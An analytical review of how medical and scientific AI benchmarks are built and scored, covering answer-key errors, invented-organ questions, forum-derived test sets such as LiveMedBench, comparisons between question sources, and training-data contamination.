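Reviewers have since found many faulty items in Humanity's Last Exam. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) accepted 668 of the 2,500 items unchanged, revised 1,143 and classed 689 as uncertain. Some revisions corrected the question or the worked solution rather than the answer key. Eight models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on average on the corrected benchmark, and 30 to 40 points higher on items where the original question or answer was wrong. The reviewers work for Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models,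 and they used models' answers as one sign that an item might be faulty. Human experts made the final decisions, but this procedure could still shift some keys towards the answers models tend to give.

In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), Ansari, Sun and colleagues had physicists audit 98 physics questions from the same benchmark, all of which OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt. The physicists attributed only eight of the failures to the model and four to grading errors. They found that the question or its reference answer was defective in the other 86. Removing those 86 questions raised the model's score from 47.3% to 78.7%.

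Most of that rise comes from dividing by fewer questions. The model answered about 95 of the original 202 questions correctly, and 95 out of the remaining 116 is 82%. (The audit and the scores come from separate runs, so the figures don't match exactly.) The result therefore depends on whether the physicists were right to judge the 86 questions faulty. They also checked only answers that had been marked wrong, so a question with an incorrect answer key would have stayed in if the model's answer matched the key.

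Their work on CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 expert-written problems about the physics of materials, is more convincing because they repaired the questions instead of deleting them. They fixed 29 and dropped one, and the same model's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%. Many such repairs add a missing assumption. In CritPt, another expert-written benchmark they audited, the answer to one question was an energy that differs by a factor of four between two common conventions, and the question didn't specify which to use.

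Chandra and colleagues ran into the problem while marking. They had first counted several more of GPT-6 Astra's answers as wrong. When the contributors went back over those problems, they found subtle errors in their own solutions, and in every case the corrected solution agreed with the model. That is how its score came to be 49 out of 50. Here too only the disagreements prompted a second look, but this matters less than in a multiple-choice test. Two separate calculations rarely arrive at the same wrong number when the number is hard to guess. (Some contributors used AI tools for their own solutions, which weakens the argument a little.)

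The formula above also gives the chance that the answer key is wrong when a model disagrees with it. If 5% of keys are wrong and a model correctly answers 98% of the questions whose keys are right, that chance is 72%. Experts who write questions for such a model should expect most of its apparent mistakes to be errors in their own answer keys.

### An invented organ

Inventing the facts is the surest way to make them new. Griot and colleagues did this with the Glianorex, the imaginary organ on which models averaged 64% and two physicians 27%. A physician wrote a short account of its discovery, anatomy, hormones, diseases and diagnostic tests. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each expanded the account into a textbook of about 35,000 words, then wrote four-option questions from it (264 and 224 respectively). They also translated everything into French. The models being tested never saw the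 textbooks.

In a further experiment, Griot and colleagues showed a model, DeepSeek-V3, only the four options, without the question. It still chose the right one 46.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% when it could read the question and 25% for guessing. So the options alone gave it nearly half of its advantage over guessing. Its written reasoning suggests that it preferred highly specific options, picked those that looked most like a carefully built exam answer, and assumed that the invented diseases behaved like real autoimmune ones. Sometimes it made up facts about the organ. It did not pick options by their length.

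To see how much such cues could add to the score on a real test, suppose a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and gets a share g of the remaining ones right from cues or luck. Its score is then s = k + (1 − k)g, which rearranges to

k = (s − g) / (1 − g)

A model that scores 95% knows 93% of the answers if it guesses at random among four options on the rest (g = 0.25). If cues helped it as much as they did on the Glianorex questions (g = 0.64), it would know 86%. The correction is much larger for a weaker model, and one that scored 64% might know none of the answers.

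But 0.64 is probably too high for questions written by people. The two physicians had taken at least one part of the American licensing examination within the past five years and must have known the usual tricks, which didn't help them here. Language models apparently leave cues that other language models pick up. Griot and colleagues also found that models with higher MedQA scores tended to do better on the Glianorex, and took this as a sign that some of the progress on medical benchmarks comes from better pattern recognition. It could equally mean that stronger models are better at both medicine and pattern recognition. A version of the test written entirely by physicians would help decide between these explanations.

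### After publication

Once researchers publish the questions they have written, later models may learn them in training. In 2015 Hannah Semigran and colleagues published 45 vignettes in the *BMJ*, a medical journal, to test symptom checkers, the websites and apps that suggest a diagnosis from a list of symptoms. Publication had little effect on such tests at the time, because symptom checkers generally didn't learn from web pages. Researchers later used the same vignettes to test GPT-4, which was trained on text from years after they had appeared and so could have recalled them, just as it could have recalled questions from an old exam.

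The same is happening to the newer sets. The article by Goodman and colleagues includes some of the questions, along with ChatGPT's answers and the physicians' corrections. In one entry, ChatGPT classified a melanoma 1.2 mm deep, without ulceration or spread to the lymph nodes, as stage IA, and the correction gives stage IB. A model trained on that page is trained on both the question and the right answer. Even the Glianorex has had a published description since July 2025. Chandra and colleagues asked contributors to hold back their solutions for a while, but one solution appeared soon after the experiments, and anyone can now download the problems.

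Researchers can reword old questions to restore some of their novelty, or keep most of their questions private, as with the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. But errors in private questions are harder to find. Outside reviewers could correct the answer key of Humanity's Last Exam only because they could read the questions.

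## Questions from web forums, patient advice sites and clinicians

Patients who ask for help online leave out facts a doctor would need, add others that don't matter, and sometimes describe a worry without asking a question. One person wrote to a forum after getting bleach in an eye, afraid of going blind. Another had swallowed a toothpick and wanted to know the risk of dying. An exam question about either accident would give the patient's age, the timing and the findings in a standard order, followed by four or five answer options.

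A test built from such messages is closer to what people type into a chatbot, but it has no authoritative answer key. Researchers usually rely instead on a reply posted by one physician, often a volunteer who has never examined the patient.

### 195 exchanges from Reddit

The best-known study of this kind, *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (Ayers, Poliak and colleagues, 2023), is now mainly of historical interest. It used exchanges from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum that then had about 474,000 members. Anyone can reply there, but moderators check health professionals' credentials and display them beside their replies. The researchers drew 195 exchanges at random from October 2022, each with a member's question and a verified physician's first reply, so the sample excluded questions that no physician had answered. In December 2022 they pasted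 each question into a fresh session of ChatGPT (GPT-3.5).

Three health professionals judged each pair of replies, in random order and without labels. They preferred ChatGPT's reply in 78.6% of the 585 comparisons. They also rated 78.5% of ChatGPT's replies as good or very good, compared with 22.1% of the physicians' replies.

These preferences don't show how often ChatGPT was right. Ayers and colleagues averaged the raters' opinions because there was no "ground truth" to mark the replies against, and the raters didn't check the replies separately for errors. James Davenport, a professor of information technology, discussed the toothpick case in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study comparing physician and AI chatbot responses* (2023). The physician had written that the toothpick had probably reached the intestines, while ChatGPT told the patient that without symptoms it was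 safe to assume the toothpick had passed through. Davenport thought the physician's reply was more accurate, but all three raters preferred ChatGPT's.

Davenport also doubted that the blinding worked, since ChatGPT's replies averaged 211 words and the physicians' 52. Length does seem to have affected the preference for ChatGPT, which fell to 62% when the physician's reply was among the longest quarter. Recognising ChatGPT's replies may not have led evaluators to favour them, though. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?* repeated the comparison with a large group of online participants, who again favoured the chatbot's replies but gave higher empathy ratings to replies they believed a physician had written, whoever the real author was.

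Another objection is that the questions and replies were public. Davenport argued that doctors writing for everyone to read made no attempt at empathy. Public threads can also end up in training data, but the dates make that unlikely here. The posts were from October 2022, and because of the model's training cutoff, the Vanderbilt physicians who tested the same version of ChatGPT had kept to guidelines that hadn't changed since the start of 2021. A model trained today could have been trained on all of these threads.

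### How good the replies are

Specialists have since marked forum replies for correctness. In *Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?*, Armbruster, Bussmann and colleagues (2024) randomly picked 20 questions from each of five fields on a German website where a panel of specialists answers patients, again leaving out questions without a reply. They put the 100 questions to ChatGPT with GPT-4 in August 2023. Three specialists in the relevant field then rated both answers to each question on a five-point scale, where 3 means partially correct and 4 mostly correct. ChatGPT averaged 4.51 and the panel 3.55.

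The specialists found potentially harmful advice in about 5% of cases for ChatGPT and 16.6% for the panel. These percentages appear to count each specialist's judgement separately, and the specialists seldom agreed on which answers were potentially harmful. At least one specialist flagged 16 of ChatGPT's 100 answers, but a second specialist flagged only one of those. Even so, a benchmark that used the panel's replies as its answer key would sometimes mark a model down for giving better advice than the panel.

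People don't reliably prefer the better reply. Armbruster and colleagues also asked 64 patients to rate the answers, and the patients found ChatGPT's potentially harmful answers as useful as the others.

For *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*, Cornelisse, Kousa and colleagues (2026) returned to r/AskDocs. On 3 June 2025 they collected the 50 newest health questions, each with the most upvoted reply from a user tagged as a physician. Taking the newest questions on a fixed day leaves researchers little room to choose ones that suit a model, although questions from a single forum at a single time are a narrow sample. On 18 August they put the questions to GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and four doctors rated all the replies on ten qualities, including accuracy, safety and completeness.

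For nine of the ten qualities, at least 45% of the ratings of the physician-tagged replies were negative. Over 90% of the ratings of Gemini's replies were positive on nine qualities. Cornelisse and colleagues say they included the forum replies as examples of what is publicly available, not as benchmarks of physicians' performance. That seems right, and it applies equally to the 2022 replies, because a few lines typed for a stranger will do badly on completeness whoever writes them.

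### How LiveMedBench turns a thread into a test case

Yan, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LiveMedBench*, try to turn forum replies into a usable answer key automatically. The benchmark is "live" in that new items are added every week. The threads come from four sites: iCliniq, where patients put questions to doctors; the Student Doctor Network, where students and doctors discuss cases; and DXY and Medlive, two Chinese platforms for health professionals. Its "real-world" questions therefore do not all come from patients. The version described in the paper has 2,756 cases, 1,568 in English and 1,188 in Chinese.

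A first filter keeps threads posted since 1 January 2023 that have a clinical tag, at least one term from the World Health Organization's classifications, and a reply from a verified physician. It drops duplicates and any thread that depends on images, sound or video. Three language models with different instructions then process the remaining threads.

The first, the Screener, separates the thread into the patient's facts, the question and the physician's advice. Its instructions are to remove greetings, thanks and "emotional fluff", and to make implied questions explicit. For example, "I am worried about this lump" becomes a question about what could cause the lump and whether it needs urgent care.

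The Validator rejects questions that are too vague, such as "I feel bad". It then lists the facts needed for an answer and calculates what fraction of them the patient supplied. For a headache, the list might be onset, severity, frequency and triggers. The fraction must exceed one half, so the Validator also rejects a question that gives only two of these four facts.

The Validator also compares each piece of the physician's advice with guidelines and research that a search program retrieves. Supported advice scores 1, standard and safe advice that the texts don't mention scores 0.5, and contradicted advice scores 0. A case is removed if any advice is contradicted or if the overall score is 0.5 or lower. If the overall score is an average, as it appears to be, a case is removed when all the advice is standard and safe but the retrieved texts mention none of it, because it scores exactly 0.5.

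Finally, the Controller checks every remaining fact against the original thread. If it finds an invented detail, it discards the case; otherwise, it rewrites the facts as fluent prose.

Another model turns the physician's advice into grading criteria. It assigns the case one of five themes, such as emergency referral, and keeps only the advice that bears on it. Each remaining point becomes a yes-or-no criterion with a weight between −10 and 10, and negative weights penalise errors. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 reads the tested model's answer and decides which criteria it meets. The score for the case is

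(sum of the weights of all criteria met) / (sum of the positive weights)

and a result below zero counts as zero. Suppose that naming norovirus as the cause earns 10, advising fluids earns 5, and recommending antibiotics costs 10. An answer that names norovirus and advises fluids scores 15/15, or 100%. If it also recommends antibiotics, it scores 5/15, or 33%.

Two physicians checked 50 cases. They accepted 96% and 91% of the criteria, and GPT-4.1's scores correlated with theirs at 0.54. A model that just gave each answer an overall mark reached 0.26, so the criteria help. But 0.54 still leaves much disagreement about individual cases.

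The best of the 38 models, GPT-5.2, scored 39.2%. The criteria come from what physicians wrote in one thread, so correct advice that they left out earns nothing, and a different but defensible treatment loses marks. The score is therefore not the percentage of patients who got good advice. Yan and colleagues report no score for a second physician answering the same cases, who might also fall well short of 100%.

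### Lower scores on newer cases

Of the 38 models, 32 scored lower on cases posted after their training cutoff, or after their release if the developer had not disclosed a cutoff. The largest fall was 3.99 points, for Kimi K2. But Yan and colleagues compared the later cases with the full set, which includes those same later cases. Let w be the share of later cases, L the score on them and E the score on earlier ones. The score on the full set is F = wL + (1 − w)E, so the reported fall is

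F − L = (1 − w)(E − L)

If half the cases are later ones, a fall of 4 points means that accuracy differs by 8 points between earlier and later cases. If a quarter are later ones, the same fall means a gap of 5.3 points. The reported falls therefore understate the gaps, most of all for models with old cutoffs, because more of the cases come after those cutoffs.

Yan and colleagues attribute the falls to contamination and outdated knowledge, though the later cases could also be harder. The count of 32 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the models were tested on many of the same later cases, and a difficult batch would lower all their scores.

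They also ran six models on cases from January 2026, first without help and then with passages retrieved from outside medical sources.

| Model | Full set, no retrieval (%) | January 2026, no retrieval (%) | January 2026, with retrieval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 39.23 | 36.84 | 37.17 |
| Grok 4.1 | 28.28 | 24.21 | 27.39 |
| Baichuan M3 | 25.61 | 24.54 | 25.21 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 25.03 | 23.24 | 24.18 |
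| GLM-4.5 | 22.46 | 16.19 | 20.45 |
| Qwen3-14B | 15.45 | 8.68 | 15.47 |

Retrieval recovered about a seventh of the points GPT-5.2 had lost and all of those Qwen3-14B had lost. The models looked up medical knowledge rather than old forum threads, so the gain suggests that some of their failures on new cases came from missing facts. But it doesn't settle why scores fell, because the researchers did not run retrieval on the full set. If retrieval would have added four points to GLM-4.5's score there too, the gap would be as wide as before.

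The paper's own error analysis also fits poorly with a lack of knowledge as the cause of the loss. GPT-4.1 classified the failures in each model's 100 worst cases and attributed none of GLM-4.5's to knowledge gaps. Far more often, it found that models had ignored details of the particular patient. Contamination could still explain part of the loss, but the experiment gives no estimate of how much.

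### Whose questions remain

People who post on health forums are not a random sample of patients. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their sources may carry the demographic biases of internet users in the United States and China. Ayers and colleagues note that patients often write to their own doctors about test results, prescriptions and appointments, which a stranger on a forum can't handle.

Including only posts that a physician answered changes the sample again, because the physicians are volunteers who choose what to answer. Suppose half of all posts are clear and half are muddled, and physicians answer 60% of the clear ones but only 20% of the muddled ones. Three quarters of the answered posts would then be clear.

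LiveMedBench's rule about missing facts has a larger effect. The Validator discards threads in which the patient left out most of what matters, and the right response to those is often to ask for more information. Asking for context is the theme of only 4.5% of the remaining cases. Yan and colleagues report that even the top models frequently fail to ask for missing information before giving advice, so the discarded threads might have been some of the most revealing. The Screener and the Controller also remove much of the real-world noise that the researchers say they keep. A LiveMedBench score is best read as a score on tidied, text-only cases that a physician chose to answer.

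### AI-written replies and forum text in training data

ChatGPT appeared on 30 November 2022, a month after the exchanges that Ayers and colleagues sampled, so those physicians could not have used it. LiveMedBench starts in January 2023. Its sites verify that the person replying is a physician, but a physician could still have used a chatbot to write the reply, and Yan and colleagues describe no check for this. If a doctor pasted in a chatbot's answer, other models would score higher under the benchmark's criteria for agreeing with it, even where it was wrong.

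Language models also select, rewrite and grade the cases. The grader, GPT-4.1, comes from the same company as the top two models. A simple bias towards that company's models doesn't explain the ranking, since GPT-4.1 scored only 13.8% and the older GPT-4o about 5%, behind several competitors.

Developers also use forum text to train models. According to *HumanRankEval* (2024), a benchmark of questions from the StackExchange network, 2% of the text used to train Meta's first Llama model came from that network. *Leveraging Generative AI and Large Language Models*, a review of medical uses, describes the model ChatDoctor, whose developers trained it further on 100,000 conversations between patients and physicians from a consultation website. *HumanRankEval* argues that if the question-and-answer pairs used in this later training overlap with the test, they are more likely to inflate scores than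 raw web pages are.

New threads avoid the problem of test questions appearing in training data, but only for a while. The r/AskDocs questions date from June 2025, after the cutoffs that Yan and colleagues list for GPT-5 (October 2024) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (January 2025). But both models ran in apps that can search the web, so by August they could in principle have found the threads. LiveMedBench's cases will lose this advantage too, and faster, because LiveMedBench publishes dated snapshots together with the grading criteria for every case.

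### Questions that clinicians send to experts

Some hospitals employ specialists to answer clinicians' questions. At Vanderbilt University Medical Center, doctors can send questions about a patient's care to librarians, who search the literature and send back a summary of the evidence. Blasingame, Koonce and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating a large language model's ability to answer clinicians' requests*, put 216 of these questions to an in-house version of GPT-4. Pairs of librarians first picked out the essential points of each original summary. GPT-4's answer contained all of them for 180 questions (83.3%), some for 35, and none for one.

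This answer key is more reliable than a forum reply, because a trained searcher compiled it from the literature and two colleagues agreed on what mattered. But an answer counted as correct if it included every essential point. The librarians did not check what GPT-4 added to those points, so an answer that also contained a dangerous mistake would still count as correct. They did look up the 162 references GPT-4 gave in a sample of answers, and could find only 60.

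The selection probably also made the test easier. Blasingame and colleagues dropped questions for which the librarians had found no answer in the literature, split requests with several parts into single questions, and reworded some questions for clarity.

Contamination is less of a worry than with forum threads because the questions, though they all date from before GPT-4's training cutoff, have stayed in the hospital's files. GPT-4 may have been trained on the studies behind an answer, but on nothing that included the question and its summary together. However, outsiders can't check the items.

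*First, do NOHARM* (2025), a benchmark of clinical consultations, releases 30% of its cases and withholds the rest. To learn how cheating would affect scores, the researchers built two systems that exploited the released cases. Both scored nearly perfectly on those cases and clearly worse on the private ones. None of the evaluated models showed this pattern.

Clinicians' questions can also reverse the result from r/AskDocs. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues (2025) took 70 consecutive queries from the drug information centre of Hannover Medical School, nearly all from physicians and about a particular patient. They entered the queries into ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) in the original German, including unexplained abbreviations. Three raters preferred the centre's replies in 97% to 100% of cases. The most experienced rater found factual errors in 56% of ChatGPT's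 replies and 17% of the centre's. In one reply, ChatGPT described Actrapid, a brand of insulin, as a painkiller.

The raters recognised nearly every ChatGPT reply, which may have widened the gap. But the same model, GPT-3.5, had beaten the Reddit physicians, so the questions and the human replies probably account for much of the difference. The Hannover queries were more technical, and the human replies were far more careful because a team drafted each one and a senior physician approved it, typically after 30 minutes to two hours of work.

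Whether a model scores above or below people can depend on who answers the same questions. In *Artificial intelligence chatbot vs pathology faculty and residents*, ChatGPT scored 4.10 on questions that had come up at a treatment planning conference. Senior pathologists scored 4.75, though their difference from ChatGPT could be due to chance. Trainees scored 3.50 after looking things up and 2.87 without preparation.

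## How far scores differ between sources

If one model is tested on exam questions and another on patients' questions, their scores can differ because of the models or because of the questions. Testing the same model on questions from several sources rules out differences between models as the cause.

### 256 questions about pituitary tumours

*Evaluation of ChatGPT as a supplementary tool for pituitary adenomas* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested ChatGPT, running GPT-4, in March 2025 on 256 questions about a common tumour of the pituitary, a hormone gland at the base of the brain. Sixty questions came from patients and their families at four neurosurgical centres in China. The researchers removed duplicates, corrected the grammar and translated these questions into English. They wrote another 23 from clinical guidelines and used the guidelines' recommendations as the answer key. The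 other 173 came from published question banks, but only 20 of those were multiple choice.

The researchers asked each question twice, in separate chats. Two senior neurosurgeons graded every answer as correct, partly correct but usable, a mixture of right and wrong, or completely wrong, and a third settled their disagreements. An answer with either of the top two grades counted as "reliable". The counts of correct answers in the table were calculated from the published percentages.

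| Source | Questions | Share of all questions | Correct | Reliable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question banks | 173 | 67.6% | 82 (47.4%) | 131 (75.7%) |
| Patients and families | 60 | 23.4% | 43 (71.7%) | 57 (95.0%) |
| Guidelines | 23 | 9.0% | 18 (78.3%) | 23 (100%) |
| All | 256 | 100% | 143 (55.9%) | 211 (82.4%) |

ChatGPT scored 24 points higher on the patients' questions than on the question banks, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11 to 38 points. The smaller gap between the patients' questions and the guideline questions could easily be due to chance, since there were only 23 guideline questions.

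The overall figure (which Chen and colleagues print as 55.8%) is a weighted mean of the three scores. If source i supplies a share wᵢ of the questions and the model's accuracy on them is aᵢ, overall accuracy is

A = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃

The overall score weights each source's accuracy by its share of the questions: 0.676 × 47.4 + 0.234 × 71.7 + 0.090 × 78.3 = 55.9%. This is closest to the question-bank score because two thirds of the questions came from question banks. That share reflects how many suitable questions the researchers found, not how often people ask such questions.

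With equal weights, the overall accuracy is (47.4 + 71.7 + 78.3) / 3 = 65.8%, ten points higher for the same answers. On the looser "reliable" standard, equal weights raise the figure from 82.4% to 90.2%. Equal weights are not inherently more correct, and they make 23 guideline questions count for a third of the result. For someone who wants to know how ChatGPT handles patients' questions, the relevant figure is the 71.7% it scored on those questions alone. The three separate scores would serve most readers best.

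Why the question banks produced the lowest score is less clear. Chen and colleagues suggest that guideline answers are fairly generic, while bank questions require analysis and information from several places. Grading may also have contributed. The surgeons could check answers to guideline questions against written recommendations, but they had to decide for themselves what counted as a good answer to a patient's question, and a general question usually has several. A strict standard for "correct" doesn't explain much of the gap, though, because the score on patients' questions is still 19 points higher than the score on the question banks under the looser standard.

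The scores are also noisier than the table suggests. ChatGPT's two answers to each question received the same grade only 68.4% of the time, and the paper doesn't explain how it combined the two grades into one result.

### AMBOSS and the official sample questions

The best-known comparison between a commercial question bank and official questions is now mainly of historical interest. In *How Does ChatGPT Perform on the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE)?*, Gilson, Safranek and colleagues (2023) tested the 15 December 2022 version of ChatGPT on two sets of questions. The first was 100 Step 1 and 100 Step 2 questions from AMBOSS, the subscription service that also supplied part of MedQA. The second was the free sample questions from the NBME, the examining body. After they removed questions with images or with answers in table form, 87 official questions remained for Step 1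 and 102 for Step 2.

ChatGPT scored 44% on the AMBOSS questions for Step 1 and 64.4% on the official ones. For Step 2 it scored 42% and 57.8%. The gaps are 20 points (95% interval 6 to 34) and 16 points (2 to 29). Both are too large to attribute to chance, although the intervals are wide.

ChatGPT may have scored differently on the two sets because it had seen the official questions, the only set that was all freely available, in training, or because the sets differ in difficulty. Gilson and colleagues report results by difficulty, on the five-level scale that AMBOSS gives its questions. On the easiest level, ChatGPT scored 64.3% for Step 1 and 60% for Step 2, almost the same as on the official questions. If the official samples were about as easy as those AMBOSS questions, difficulty alone would explain the gaps for both Steps. This is uncertain because the two figures rest on only 14 and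 25 questions, and the paper has no results for people who took both sets.

AMBOSS offers users a hint called an "Attending Tip". When the researchers added it to the same questions, ChatGPT's scores rose by 12 points for Step 1 and 11 for Step 2, more than half of the gap between AMBOSS and official questions on each exam. ChatGPT could similarly do better on official questions if they give slightly more guidance.

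Two older models were tested on the same four sets. InstructGPT, a close relative of ChatGPT, also scored 16 to 18 points higher on the official questions. GPT-3 scored about as well as guessing on all four sets. Guessing does equally well on easy and hard questions, so GPT-3's scores can't show whether some sets are harder than others.

### Different scores from one question bank

In June 2023, Knoedler, Knoedler and colleagues entered nearly the whole AMBOSS Step 1 bank, 2,377 questions, into ChatGPT by hand (*In-depth analysis of ChatGPT's performance based on specific signaling words and phrases*, 2024). ChatGPT got 1,312 right, which is 55.8% of those it answered, or 55.2% if the 26 it didn't answer are counted as wrong. Many of the same researchers tested ChatGPT on 3,000 Step 2 questions, and it scored 57.7% (Alfertshofer, Knoedler and colleagues, *Analyzing Question Characteristics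 Influencing ChatGPT's Performance in 3000 USMLE®-Style Questions*, 2024).

These scores are 12 and 16 points higher than the earlier ones from the same question bank. Knoedler and colleagues attribute the difference to the small samples in the earlier study, but chance is unlikely to explain both gaps. If ChatGPT answers 55.8% of the Step 1 bank correctly, a random sample of 100 questions would give a score of 44% or less only about once in a hundred tries. For Step 2, a score of 42% or less would come up about once in a thousand.

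A harder mix of questions doesn't explain it either. Alfertshofer and colleagues say that AMBOSS's lowest difficulty level covers the easiest 20% of questions and its highest level the hardest 5%. Of the 100 Step 1 questions in the earlier sample, 14 were at the lowest level and nine at the highest, so the sample was a little too hard. ChatGPT scored 64.3% at the lowest level, 45.5% on the three middle levels together, and 0% at the highest. Reweighting these results to match the whole bank gives

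0.20 × 64.3 + 0.75 × 45.5 + 0.05 × 0 = 47.0%

That closes three of the twelve points. The same calculation for Step 2 lowers the score slightly, from 42% to 41%.

The earlier study left out questions with table answers, which should have raised its scores, so this difference in format doesn't explain why they were lower. ChatGPT got only 27.1% of such questions right in the later Step 2 study.

That leaves two explanations. Gilson and colleagues don't say how they chose their 200 questions, which may have been unusually hard for ChatGPT in ways the difficulty levels don't capture. Or ChatGPT may have changed between the studies. Both groups tested versions based on GPT-3.5, but OpenAI updated the service regularly. ChatGPT also did better relative to people on the full bank, where it was within 2.4 points of the average AMBOSS user, than on the earlier Step 1 questions, where it ranked at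 the 30th percentile. If the earlier questions had just been harder for everyone, its rank would have been about the same.

With the later AMBOSS scores, the advantage of the official questions shrinks to 9 points for Step 1 and almost nothing for Step 2. This comparison mixes two versions of ChatGPT, so it can't show that the original gap was false. But scores within one question bank can differ by 12 to 16 points, so a gap of 16 to 20 points between two banks is poor evidence of contamination.

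### Higher scores on public questions

Researchers have taken higher scores on older or public questions as a sign that models saw those questions in training. The lower scores that models get on newer Medbullets questions than on MedQA could be read the same way. *Evaluating ChatGPT-4 Plus in Ophthalmology* cites a GPT-4 score of 84% on questions from OphthoQuestions, a practice bank for eye doctors, and suggests that the score may be misleading because the questions were publicly available. For comparison, it cites scores of 71.6% and 81% from two tests of GPT-4 on the American Academy of Ophthalmology's Basic and Clinical Science Course (BCSC) questions. Those two scores differ by more than nine points even though they come from the same bank, while the score on the public questions is only three points above the higher one.

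Contamination is one of at least five possible reasons for a higher score on a public set, and each predicts something different.

| Possible cause | What should follow if it is responsible |
|---|---|
| Contamination | People do no better on the public set, and the model's advantage disappears when the public questions are replaced with equivalent new ones |
| Difficulty | People also do better on the public set, and the gap shrinks between questions of equal difficulty |
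| Topic | The gap shrinks when both sets cover the same topics in the same proportions |
| Format | The gap shrinks when both sets contain only one type of question |
| Grading | The gap changes with the grader or the standard; with multiple choice, only errors in the answer key can cause it |

The mix of topics can have a large effect on a score. In the full Step 1 bank, ChatGPT got 77.9% of the questions on behavioural health right and 44.7% of those on the heart and circulation. Suppose two sets contain only these two topics, and behavioural health makes up 80% of one and 20% of the other. ChatGPT would score about 71% on the first and 51% on the second. Topic mix alone, without any recall, could therefore produce a gap as large as the one between the official questions and the AMBOSS sample for Step 1.

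Large gaps also occur when neither set is public. In *Evaluating the Performance of ChatGPT in Ophthalmology*, Antaki, Touma and colleagues used personal subscriptions in January 2023 to draw 260 questions each from the BCSC bank and OphthoQuestions. They took 20 from each of 13 subject areas, so the mix of broad topics was the same in both sets. ChatGPT scored 55.8% on BCSC and 42.7% on OphthoQuestions. If the BCSC bank alone had been free online, many readers would have taken the 13-point gap as a sign of contamination.

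In the pituitary study, ChatGPT did much worse on the bank questions, which were published, than on the patients' questions, which probably weren't, at least not in the researchers' English wording. Some of the bank questions could still have been in its training data, and other differences between the sources may have outweighed any benefit from recall. So a lower score on a public set doesn't rule out contamination.

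A fairer test compares a free and a paid question set from the same examining body. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* did this with 376 free official sample questions and 2,173 questions from self-assessments bought from the NBME. Given five example questions with answers, GPT-4 scored 86.70% on the free set and 86.65% on the paid set. The older GPT-3.5 scored 58.8% on the free set and 53.6% on the paid set.

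GPT-4's equal scores don't rule out that it recalled some of the free questions. If GPT-3.5's whole advantage of 5.2 points came from perfect recall, it must have recalled about 11% of them, since it would have got 53.6% right anyway. The same amount of recall would add only about 1.5 points to GPT-4's score, because that score is much higher. The free set is too small to detect a difference of that size, as its margin of error is about 3.4 points either way. GPT-3.5's advantage could also be due to chance, but only barely.

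### The limits of human difficulty statistics

Each question bank calculates the share of people who answer a question correctly from its own users, so matching two sets of questions on that share doesn't ensure that they are equally hard. If one bank has stronger users, a question that 60% of them get right may be harder than a 60% question in the other bank. Antaki and colleagues found no significant difference in difficulty between their two samples by this measure. They also report average human scores of 74% for the BCSC bank and 61% for OphthoQuestions, and ChatGPT's scores on the two banks also differed by 13 points. The human averages aren't enough to tell whether OphthoQuestions is harder or its users are weaker.

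Even if the same people answered both sets, matching would only partly work, because different questions are hard for models and for people. In the German licensing examinations, the correlation between students' and models' difficulty rankings was about 0.3. Squaring that gives about 0.1, so the students' ranking accounts for roughly a tenth of the variation in the models' ranking. *Assessing the Efficacy of Ortho GPT*, a study of orthopaedic examination questions, found no meaningful correlation.

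Part of the reason is that the best models get nearly everything right, which leaves little variation to correlate. García-Hidalgo, Carpio-Salmerón and colleagues (2026) tried to allow for this in *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models on 4 Spanish Health Professions*. They tested GPT-5.2 and three Claude 4.5 models on Spain's January 2026 entrance examinations for specialist training in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy, using a total of 12 configurations with different prompts and reasoning settings. All 12 answered 668 of 828 questions correctly, and the correlation with human difficulty was 0.40.

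The researchers then simulated models for which the same questions are hard as for people, but which are better at every question by the same amount. Even with so many perfect results, the simulation gave a correlation of 0.63. It also predicted about 51 questions that every configuration answered correctly but fewer than half of the candidates who answered got right, whereas the actual number was 147. High scores alone therefore don't explain the low correlation, at least if the models' advantage is as uniform as the simulation assumes.

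Human results were more useful for comparing whole examinations. Candidates did best in medicine (67.7%), then pharmacy, nursing and psychology (55.2%), and the models' average scores followed the same order, from 95.9% down to 89.8%. Differences on individual questions partly cancel out across 200 questions. But four examinations are a small sample, and the models received the images only for the medical one.

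The size of the adjustment for difficulty depends on the model. Between the easiest and hardest groups of AMBOSS Step 1 questions, users' accuracy fell by 71 points and ChatGPT's by 54, or about 0.76 points for each point users lost. In the Spanish study, the models, which were newer, lost only about 0.33 points for each point people lost. A set on which people score 13 points lower would therefore be expected to lower the 2023 ChatGPT's score by about 10 points and the newer models' scores by about 4. If the users of the two ophthalmology question banks were equally able, difficulty could account for about 10 of the 13 points between ChatGPT's scores on them.

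## Contamination and memorisation: definitions and methods of detection

A gap between two scores is weak evidence of contamination, so researchers also look for it more directly, by searching training text for the test items or by checking whether a model can reproduce them. For MedQA's test questions, reported overlap with training text ranges from 0.24% to 99.21%, probably in large part because research groups differed in what they counted as a match.

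### Grades of contamination

In an invented test item, a 58-year-old man wakes at night with severe pain and swelling in his right big toe, and the question is which crystals his joint fluid contains. The answer is monosodium urate, because he has gout. Several kinds of training text could contaminate this item.

| Grade | Example of a training text | What a model could learn from it |
|---|---|---|
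| Question without answer | A student posts the question on a forum and nobody replies | The wording |
| Question with answer | A quiz site prints the question with "monosodium urate" below it | The wording and the answer |
| Near copy | The same sentences about a 61-year-old man and his left toe, with the answer | The answer, attached to almost the same wording |
| Semantic duplicate | "Dad's toe blew up overnight, what will they see in the fluid?", with a reply that names urate crystals | The answer to the same problem in different words |

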